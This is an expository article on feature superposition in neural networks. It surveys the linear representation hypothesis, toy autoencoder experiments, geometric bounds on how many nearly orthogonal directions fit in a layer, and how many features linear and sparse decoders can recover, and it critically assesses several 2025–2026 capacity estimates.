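# How Many Features a Neural Network Can Store, and What Feature Counts Miss

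## Features, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of that list, written d, is the layer's width, and in large language models it is typically in the thousands. A feature is a property of the input that these numbers encode, such as that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Language models seem to need far more features than any one layer has numbers. The leading explanation for how they manage this is that a layer gives each feature its own direction in d-dimensional space and lets the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Mathematics can partly determine how many features fit into a layer this way, but finding out how many a particular trained network holds requires experiments.

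### Features as directions

Let m be the number of features, and let $z_i$ be the value of feature i on a given input, zero if the feature is absent. Each feature has a feature direction $a_i$, a list of d numbers that the layer adds to its activation vector when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. The whole activation vector h is then a sum:

$$h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m = Az$$

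Here A is the table with the m directions as its columns, and z is the list of all m feature values. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Computing a feature's value from raw text can be nonlinear, and surely is very nonlinear for a feature such as sarcasm.

The claim that networks store features this way is the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that early language models assigned to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its current popularity. They argued that linear storage suits networks because most of their computation consists of linear maps, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation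 Hypothesis*, count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The evidence that networks store features linearly is good for some features and poor for others. Even the evidence from word arithmetic depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. Nanda and colleagues trained linear readouts on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The readouts were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. The first result alone would have looked like evidence against linear storage.

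Lee and colleagues therefore separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for current language models. The weak version is well supported but so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, conceded that the 2022 definition had combined the claim that features add up and scale as vectors do with the claim that each feature occupies a single dimension. Olah thinks the first claim matters much more, and a feature that occupies a plane can satisfy it.

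The definition of a feature is less settled than the notation suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, but that is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify. They also considered any property that humans can understand, but that is too narrow, since a network might discover something humans have not. They settled, without much conviction, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a whole neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

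### Reading features back

A feature is of little use to the rest of the network unless something can recover its value from h. Any procedure that does so is a decoder. The simplest kind is linear: multiply each of the d numbers by a fixed weight and add up the results. A linear decoder that researchers fit with labelled examples, to read one named property, is a linear probe. If $b_i$ is the list of weights for feature i, and $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ stands for the inner product (multiply entry by entry, then sum), the reading comes out as

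$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first term is the wanted signal. The second is interference, the error that other active features cause.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that discussions of the linear representation hypothesis often conflate the claim that features are encoded linearly in the activations with the claim that a linear decoder can recover them. The vector that encodes a feature can also differ from the vector that reads it. Suppose a layer of width two encodes "cat" by adding (1, 0) and "happy" by adding (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction gives a score of 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it, when the score should be 0. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy direction, so they read "cat" perfectly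 even though the two directions overlap. A linear decoder needs the weights for each feature to be close to orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions of the other features.

This trick stops working once m exceeds d. The m × m matrix of inner products between weights and directions has rank at most d, so it cannot equal the identity matrix, which has rank m, and some interference must remain.

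Interference between features is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. For example, very few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King (Elhage and colleagues). An input is k-sparse if at most k features are active on it. If feature values lie between −1 and 1, and every unwanted inner product is smaller than ε/k in absolute value, then k active features together can shift a reading by no more than ε, regardless of how many inactive features the layer can also represent.

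A nonlinear decoder can do better than a linear one. A simple version adds a small negative offset to the linear reading and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes small interference entirely but also shrinks genuine readings a little. A far more elaborate decoder searches for a sparse list of feature values that would have produced h, such as the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. When many features are active, this search works with a narrower layer than any linear decoder needs, but the next layer of a network could hardly carry it out in one step. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on the decoder, the sparsity and the acceptable error, and a capacity figure means little without them.

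### Overlapping directions and mixed neurons

Many neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers originally turned to superposition to explain this. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons because more than d features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only d neurons. However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

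A layer of width two can store two features along its two neurons, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so a reading along either one recovers its feature without interference. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) treats this as a trivial way to spread a representation over many neurons, because the rotation doesn't change the geometry. In parts of a network where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons.

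Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, accordingly define superposition without mentioning neurons. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

- each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set;
- a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

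They measure recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

The first condition depends on angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotating the space preserves angles but stretching it does not. A suitable stretch can make two overlapping directions in a plane orthogonal. But no such change of coordinates can remove all the overlap among more than d directions in d dimensions, which is why the interesting cases of superposition are those with m greater than d.

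### The 2022 toy model

When Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper, several researchers had already speculated about superposition, but the authors knew of no unambiguous demonstration that training produces it. They built the smallest network that might. Their synthetic data consisted of lists of m feature values, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze each list into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then rebuild it:

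$$h = Az, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top}h + b)$$

This network is an autoencoder because it rebuilds its own input through a bottleneck, and it is "tied" because the same matrix A compresses the input and, transposed, rebuilds it. The offsets b let the network subtract a little from each reading. Training minimised the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by an importance weight because some features matter more than others to any real task. An identical network trained without the ReLU served as a comparison.

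With 20 features and a layer of width five, the linear network always kept the five most important features, gave them orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, where most features are active at once. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them, first as antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. The less important features went into superposition first and the most important ones last. A network with 80 features and width 20 behaved similarly. The smallest network, with five features and two dimensions, stored two features when the data were dense, four (as two antipodal pairs) when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

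The reason is that the ReLU can remove interference between features. Storing an extra feature lowers the network's error on that feature but raises its error on features that overlap with it. The paper's analysis shows that in the linear network, this added error always makes it not worth storing more than d features. With a ReLU, interference that pushes a reading below zero causes no error as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the reading back to zero. A negative offset removes small positive interference as well. Interference still causes errors on inputs where several features are active together, but these inputs become rarer as the features become sparser.

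The researchers who ran these experiments said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to language models. One major simplification is that features in the experiments switch on independently, whereas some words in real text tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on records of which of 10,000 words occurred in a stretch of text, and the directions for words that tend to occur together overlapped. "Christmas", for instance, lined up with "December", so the presence of "December" could help the network rebuild the value for "Christmas". This happened mainly when the bottleneck was tight or when training penalised large weights. Describing features as unrelated directions that only need to avoid interfering with one another therefore misses that some overlap is useful signal and that the arrangement of directions reflects the data.

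### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of all is one that anyone can work through by hand. Elhage and colleagues used it to map when superposition pays, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, worked out the recovery scores for a simple version. There are two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a layer of width one. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores them as an antipodal pair, so its single number is

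$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

Let the decoder estimate $f_1$ as ReLU(h) and $f_2$ as ReLU(−h). There are four possible inputs.

| $f_1$, $f_2$ | Probability | h | ReLU decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The decoder errs only when both features are active, because they cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty input. On that event it is off by 1 for each feature, so the mean squared error per feature is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$. Hence

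$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, at p = 0.01 about 0.99, and it tends to 1 as the features become rarer.

Now take the best linear decoder, allowing it a constant offset. The best slope for predicting $f_1$ from h is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of h. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of h is twice that, so the slope is 1/2 and the prediction is $p + h/2$. Its R² is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and h:

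$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The p cancels, so no amount of sparsity helps. For tiny p, the linear decoder outputs about 0.5 when $f_1$ alone is active and about −0.5 when $f_2$ alone is active, and reducing either error increases the other. The ReLU decoder sets the negative output to zero.

Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on p. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to $f_1$ and drop $f_2$. If the decoder then always outputs 0 for $f_2$, the total squared error is p, against $2p^2$ for the antipodal pair, so superposition has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. This comparison slightly favors superposition, because a decoder with no information about $f_2$ would do better to output its average. The error is then $p(1-p)$, and superposition is better only when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained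 networks. As they varied the second feature's sparsity and relative importance, the network switched abruptly between dropping it, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension.

This layer holds two features if the decoder has a ReLU and the inputs are sparse enough. It holds none if the decoder is linear and the tolerance is any stricter than half the variance. A researcher who got a mediocre score from a linear probe here would be wrong to conclude that the feature is missing, and Shi and colleagues warn against that inference.

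### What a count presupposes

Saying that a layer holds m features also assumes that there are m separate things to count. The equation h = Az does not guarantee this, because a different set of directions with different feature values might produce the same activation vectors.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a theorem that partly closes this gap. Suppose the equation holds exactly with at most k features active per input, the directions are separated enough for sparse feature values to be recoverable, and the inputs are varied enough to activate every combination of k features. Then no other set of directions of the same size and sparsity describes the activations equally well, and any smaller set that does must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. In that case the features can reasonably be called atomic, and there is a definite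 number of them. The paper notes that this does not prove atomic features exist. One could doubt the assumptions because the conclusion is so strong, particularly since sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to find feature directions without labels, find different features when only the random seed changes.

A network could store animals by giving each one its own direction, so that the direction for "horse" reveals nothing about the direction for "zebra". Or it could have directions for attributes such as size, hooves and stripes, and represent each animal as a sum of them. "Zebra" still has a direction in the second network, the sum of its attributes, and a list of the animals' directions might look much the same for both networks. But the list would not show that horses and zebras share most of their attributes, and one person could count a hundred animals in the second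 network where another counted a dozen attributes. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which count is right. It rules out a smaller set of directions only if that set needs fewer than twice as many features per input, and a code that uses five attributes for a single animal is well over that limit.

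## How many directions fit in a layer

A layer of width d has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, and for infinitely many if they may overlap without limit. If no two directions may overlap by more than some amount ε, the number that fit depends heavily on ε. Overlap here means the inner product of two directions of length 1 (the cosine of the angle between them), ignoring its sign. In a layer of width 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, fewer than 2,500 directions fit if the limit is 0.03, and more than 30 million fit if it is 0.3.

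### The least possible overlap

Take m directions of length 1 and form the m × m table of their inner products, $G = A^{\top}A$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to m. The diagonal of a symmetric matrix has the same sum as its eigenvalues, and G has at most d nonzero eigenvalues because each direction is a list of only d numbers. The squares of all the entries of G sum to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at m/d each, so it is at least $d(m/d)^2 = m^2/d$. Removing the m ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different directions:

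$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{m^2}{d} - m = \frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

The sum covers m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. This gives the Welch bound on the worst pair:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet both bounds exactly. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so the squared inner products of the six ordered pairs sum to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which matches the formula's 3(3 − 2)/2 = 1.5. Larger sets often cannot meet the Welch bound, because every pair would have to overlap by the same amount, which is impossible once m exceeds d(d + 1)/2.

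The same minimum applies when features are read with weights that differ from their directions, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that it holds for the inner products between any reading vectors and the feature directions, provided that each reading vector returns its own feature at full strength. This condition is needed because halving all the reading weights would halve the interference, but also the signal.

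Now put 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions. The Welch bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16384 - 768}{768 \times 16383}} \approx 0.0352$$

so the directions cannot all have overlaps below 0.035. For comparison, the squared inner product of two random directions averages 1/d, which makes their root-mean-square overlap $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.0361$. In squared terms, random directions are only about 5% above the minimum. So as far as average overlap is concerned, there is almost nothing to gain from arranging the directions cleverly.

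A random draw of 16,384 directions contains 134 million pairs, and the largest overlap among them should be about 0.2.

### Allowing a fixed overlap

The Welch bound limits the count only when the tolerance is stricter than $1/\sqrt d$. Solving it for m in that case gives

$$m \leq \frac{d(1-\varepsilon^2)}{1 - d\varepsilon^2}$$

which for d = 768 and ε = 0.03 comes to 2,484 directions. As ε approaches 0.036 the right-hand side goes to infinity, and from there on the Welch bound rules nothing out.

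With a looser tolerance, random directions are enough to show that a great many fit. The inner product of two random directions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among m random directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than $m^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this is no more than 1, some draw must have no such pairs at all. So m directions fit whenever

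$$m \leq e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For d = 768 and ε = 0.3, that is about 32 million directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about $10^{15}$. When people say that a layer has room for exponentially many features, they mean that this number grows exponentially with the width as long as ε stays fixed.

The usual citation for this fact is a more general theorem that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. A linear map can take any m points into a space of dimension proportional to $\ln m / \varepsilon^2$ while changing the distances between them only slightly, by an amount that ε controls. If the points are m orthogonal directions, their images are m nearly orthogonal directions in the smaller space.

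The exponent contains ε², so halving the tolerance ε reduces the guaranteed number of directions to its fourth root. With d = 768 and ε = 0.15, the guarantee is only about 75 directions, fewer than the 768 that fit with no overlap. This is only a lower bound, and better arrangements than random ones exist, but estimating a real layer's capacity this way requires knowing ε quite precisely.

### Shares of a dimension

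Another way to describe crowding is to ask how much of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i = \frac{|a_i|^4}{\sum_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2}$$

where the sum includes j = i and the directions may have any length. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a share of 1, and a feature that the layer doesn't store has a share of 0. If the features are independent and equally variable, $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between the feature's value and a reading along its own direction. For the antipodal pair worked out earlier, this is the R² of 1/2 that no linear decoder could beat.

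The shares sum to at most d. To see why, let $S = AA^{\top}$, so that the denominator of $C_i$ is $a_i^{\top} S a_i$, and assume the directions span the whole space, so that S has an inverse. Define the leverage of feature i as $h_i = a_i^{\top} S^{-1} a_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|a_i|^4 \leq (a_i^{\top} S a_i)(a_i^{\top} S^{-1} a_i)$$

and hence $C_i \leq h_i$. The leverages add up to the trace of $S^{-1}S$, which is d.

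The small arrangements from the 2022 toy model of superposition all use up this budget exactly:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps with the other features | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5 | 2/5 |

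Elhage and colleagues plotted the shares in trained toy models and found that they fell on distinct lines at values like these. In larger networks, the features often formed several small shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the rest, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Scherlis and colleagues proved that every arrangement whose shares sum to exactly d consists of blocks at right angles to one another, though it may have only one large block.

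They also worked out how training should divide capacity among features. If extra capacity never increases the loss, then at the optimum a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every partially represented feature. Sufficiently important features get a whole dimension, and sufficiently unimportant ones get no capacity. In a small network that had to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, the allocation depended on kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variance comes from rare large values and rises as features become sparser. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, the d most important features took one dimension each and the rest were not stored. Above 3, each extra unit of capacity reduced the loss by less than the previous one, and features of similar importance shared dimensions.

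The budget of d does not limit the number of features. In 768 dimensions, sixteen thousand features can each have a share of about 0.047 of a dimension, and a million features can have smaller shares. Any limit must come from the smallest share that is still useful.

### Trained directions compared with random ones

Borobia and colleagues show that random directions also have average overlap close to the theoretical minimum, so a value near the minimum is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement, although researchers have sometimes treated it as such. They compute the least total squared interference possible when reading feature i linearly, which is $1/h_i - 1$ for a feature with leverage $h_i$, and compare the sum over all features with the minimum that any set of m directions could achieve. The two are equal exactly when every feature has the same leverage, d/m. Random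 directions have nearly equal leverages, and in seven random sets of different shapes the sum was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. The 5% excess in the raw overlaps of the 16,384 random directions would also mostly disappear under this measure, because it uses the best reading vectors instead of the directions themselves.

Reaching the minimum also doesn't guarantee that the features are usable. Suppose a layer of width d stores 2d features in d orthogonal directions, with features i and d + i sharing a direction for each i from 1 to d. All the leverages are 1/2, so the ratio is exactly 1, but no decoder can tell which feature of a pair is active.

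Borobia and colleagues found that the trained sets of directions they examined overlap more than random ones. They took 24 sets that sparse autoencoders had found in language models and 16 sets of output directions from the neurons of another model. The ratios of all 40 were above those of random sets of the same shape, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Fitting an autoencoder might produce such an excess on any data, so they also trained autoencoders by the same recipe on ten layers of a small trained model and on the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. The copy's ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than the trained model's in every layer. This is decent evidence that the excess comes from what the model learned, though it is based on only one pair of models.

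### Estimating capacity from token embeddings

To turn the geometry into a number for a particular language model, one needs the ε that the model tolerates. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to get it from the embedding table, which assigns a vector of length d to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of token vectors. In many models the cosines cluster near zero, with a tail of high values for related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".
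2. Set ε to the mean of these cosines plus two standard deviations, on the reasoning that pairs above this level are meaningfully related and pairs below it overlap by accident.
3. Insert ε and d into a formula for the number of directions that fit.

The formula comes from a numerical experiment. Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 directions apart in widths from 32 to 4,096, recorded the worst remaining overlap, and found that it followed

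$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln(m/d)}{d}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/C}$$

with C about 1.29. Optimised directions had much smaller worst overlaps than random ones. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula implies a worst overlap of about 0.07, compared with roughly 0.2 for a random draw.

Guha applied this to 45 open models. In 14 of them, ε was above 0.2 because the average cosine between tokens was far from zero. Nearly all of these 14 use the same table to read tokens in and write them out, and Guha gives no capacity for them. The other 31 had ε below 0.1. Their estimated capacities range from about 460,000 directions for Phi 2 to about 120 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, with one outlier far higher. Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, has an estimated capacity of 40 million.

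The step from ε to these counts is seriously flawed. In the formula, ε is the largest overlap between any two directions, but here it is set to the mean plus two standard deviations, which many pairs exceed. If the cosines were normally distributed, about 12 million of the 512 million token pairs in Llama 2 7B would be above that level. The model's own 32,000 tokens therefore don't meet the formula's limit on overlap.

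The mismatch is clear for random vectors, whose cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The procedure would assign them an ε of $2/\sqrt d$, or 0.031 at a width of 4,096. The formula then gives 22 directions per dimension, about 90,000 in all, even though the vectors are untrained. Llama 2 7B's trained embeddings overlap more than random ones by this measure, since its 32,000 tokens have an ε of 0.0645, about twice that of 32,000 random directions. Guha argues that trained embeddings must pack more tightly than random directions, because the formula for random directions allows only 277 of them at Llama's ε. But that formula limits the worst overlap, which is not what Llama's ε measures.

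A larger ε may simply mean that more tokens lie close to related tokens in the embedding table, but the formula treats it as extra room for features. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, 8,192, but their ε values are 0.0996 and 0.0441. Their estimated capacities are therefore $8 \times 10^{15}$ and $4 \times 10^{7}$, which differ by a factor of almost 200 million. The two embedding tables presumably differ in some way, but it is hard to believe that the difference is in their room for features.

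The figures also depend on a long extrapolation, from at most 32,000 optimised directions to millions or billions. Guha reports two versions of the formula, one with a single fitted constant and one with four. Both match the experiment closely, but for Llama 2 7B the four-constant version gives the 40 million quoted above and the single-constant version gives about 2.2 billion.

Guha concedes that the absolute numbers are unreliable, that the threshold is a heuristic, and that nobody has shown that the tolerance found among token embeddings applies to features deeper in the network. Guha recommends using capacity only to compare models, but even that seems optimistic given the results for the two Llama models. The numerical result about optimised directions is useful on its own, but the capacities should not count as measurements of how many features these models could hold.

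### What interference costs

Measuring how much harm overlap does might be a better way to find how much is tolerable. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect this harm to the well-known pattern that larger language models have lower loss (prediction error). They trained versions of the 2022 toy model in which some features occurred more often than others, as words do. They controlled how many features the network stored by changing a training term that shrinks or grows the weights.

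When the network stored few features beyond its width, the loss came mainly from the features it left out, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. When the network stored all the features, the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between feature directions falls as 1/d, where d is the width, and the loss also fell as roughly 1/d for several quite different frequency distributions. It fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss, so storing more features reduced the loss by more than the added interference increased it.

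Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature and the vector that the model uses to predict it as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/d^{\alpha}$ and found an α of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that the interference account predicts. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind used to study scaling, they inferred an α of 0.88 ± 0.06.

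The overlap measurement adds little, since random vectors would show the same 1/d trend. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models are also deeper and have more parameters of every kind, so a fit against width alone attributes all of the improvement to width. Liu and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate because model designers keep depth and width in balance, but they don't know how that part of the loss behaves. They could change the amount of superposition in the toy model and measure the effect on the loss, but in the language models they could only observe that two trends agree.

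If interference does harm, it should do the most harm on inputs that combine strongly overlapping features. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, test this by predicting which combinations of ideas a model will get wrong before running it on them. For a set of n vectors representing the ideas in a question, they define compositional interference as

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}|\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

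The interference between two vectors is half the absolute value of their cosine. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a model questions such as when the author of *1984* was born. They recorded one activation vector for "author of 1984" and another for "birthyear of George Orwell", subtracted the average vector for similar prompts from each, and computed the interference between the results. They kept only cases in which the model could answer both simple questions, which in this example are who wrote *1984* and when Orwell was born.

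Llama-3.2-3B answered the combined questions less accurately as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 after grouping questions into bins of similar interference. The relationship was similarly strong in two larger models from other families. The interference measure also predicted errors when small transformers followed unfamiliar combinations of commands such as "jump" and "twice", and when language models answered factual questions in languages other than English. Chinese was an exception in the multilingual test on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may store facts directly in Chinese because it was trained heavily on both English and Chinese.

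These results are good evidence that the angles help predict which combinations will fail, but weaker evidence that interference between features causes the failures. The vectors are whole activations for a prompt, or averages and subspaces built from them, and nobody has identified the features inside them. Two prompts with similar activations could also be hard to combine for some other reason. Binning also makes the relationship between angles and failures look tighter than it is for individual questions. Moving two directions apart inside a trained model and checking whether the errors go away would be a more convincing test.

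### Room that goes unused

Even where a layer has room for a feature, training may leave it out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with about 50 active at once. In narrow layers the features split into two groups: some received directions of substantial length, and the rest received almost none. The network always stored more features than it had dimensions, but it stored all 10,000 only above a critical width, and only above that width did the loss fall as 1/d. Guo and colleagues' analysis, which the experiments support, puts the critical width roughly in proportion to

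$$k \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

where k here is the average number of active features. Below it, the added interference from storing every feature would cost more than ignoring some of them.

The geometry allows 10,000 directions in the narrower layers. The network leaves some features out because of how many others are active at the same time, which a limit on pairwise overlap doesn't account for. The limit also doesn't guarantee that a decoder can read the stored features, since fifty individually harmless overlaps can add up to a large error on the same input.

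## How many features can be read back

The more features are active at once, the wider a layer must be for a decoder to recover their values. The width needed also depends on the decoder. If at most k of m features are active, a decoder that searches for a small set of features to explain the activation vector needs a width roughly proportional to k. Garg and colleagues proved that a fixed linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k².

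Their result requires the decoder to return every feature's value to within ε on every k-sparse input, where values lie between −1 and 1. The designer may choose the feature directions and the decoder freely, so upper bounds on the width needed show only that some suitable layer exists, while lower bounds apply to every layer, including trained ones.

### Inputs that no decoder can tell apart

No decoder can succeed if two different inputs produce the same activation vector. Shi and colleagues give a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and feature values that are never negative. If only the first feature is active, with value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If two features are active, the activation vector lies in the sector between their directions, and only one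 pair of positive values could have produced it. A decoder that knows at most two features are active can therefore still recover both values exactly. But if all three are active with equal values, the directions cancel:

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$$

The layer then produces the same vector as it does for an empty input, even though the three directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. If feature values may be negative, two active features are enough to cause confusion. Because $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$, setting the first two features to 1 produces the same vector as setting the third to $-1$.

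Two k-sparse lists of feature values differ in at most 2k places. So when values can have either sign, all k-sparse inputs are distinguishable exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. This requires a width of at least 2k, and almost any choice of directions achieves it at that width. But the decoder might have to try every combination of k features, and a tiny error in the activation vector could completely change the recovered values.

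Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed around 2006, shows how much extra width makes recovery practical. A width of order

$$k\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough, where "of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on m or k. The feature directions must have the restricted isometry property: multiplying by A must roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse list, so that different sparse inputs give clearly different activation vectors. Random directions have this property with high probability. The decoder is basis pursuit, the search for the smallest sum of absolute values mentioned earlier. For k-sparse inputs it returns the true feature values exactly, and small errors in h cause only small errors in the answer.

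Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues estimated the constant by simulation in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). They gave a similar search algorithm the true feature directions and varied the width. Recovery began to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions.

### One fixed linear map

A linear decoder applies the same weights to every input, whichever features are active. Garg and colleagues' upper bound for such decoders uses the random directions from the previous section, with a much stricter limit on their overlap:

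1. Give each feature a direction whose d coordinates are each $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random, so that every direction has length 1.
2. Make d large enough that all overlaps are below ε/k. A width of $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ suffices for some draw.
3. Read each feature along its own direction. With overlaps this small, the total interference from up to k active features stays below ε.

The square of k appears because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/k, while the overlap of random directions shrinks only as $1/\sqrt d$, so making overlaps ten times smaller takes a hundred times the width.

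Could a cleverer choice of directions and reading weights avoid this? Garg and colleagues show that it could not do much better. Their proof returns to the m × m table of inner products between reading weights and feature directions, whose rank is at most d. Accurate reading doesn't require this table to equal the identity matrix, only to come close to it. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ has rank at least of order

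$$\frac{\ln n}{\mu^2\ln(1/\mu)}$$

provided μ is not too small for the size of the matrix. With μ set to ε/k, this means that if d is too small, at least one feature interferes with the reading of another by more than ε/k.

One such pair does no harm, because the error reaches ε only when about k features interfere with the same reading. The proof therefore applies Alon's result to every subset of about m/4k features. The table for each subset also has rank at most d, so each subset contains an interfering pair. Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, implies that this graph has at least about 2km lines. (The proof applies the theorem to the pairs without a line.) There are only m readings, so at least one of them receives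 excessive interference from 2k features. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, and an input with exactly those k features active shifts it by more than ε. A linear decoder therefore needs a width of at least order

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

With a million features and all constants set to one, the formulas give the following widths. These widths show how the requirements scale and are not estimates for any real layer.

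| Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search, sufficient: $k\ln(m/k)$ | 115 | 920 |
| Linear map, necessary: $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$ | 500 | 20,000 |
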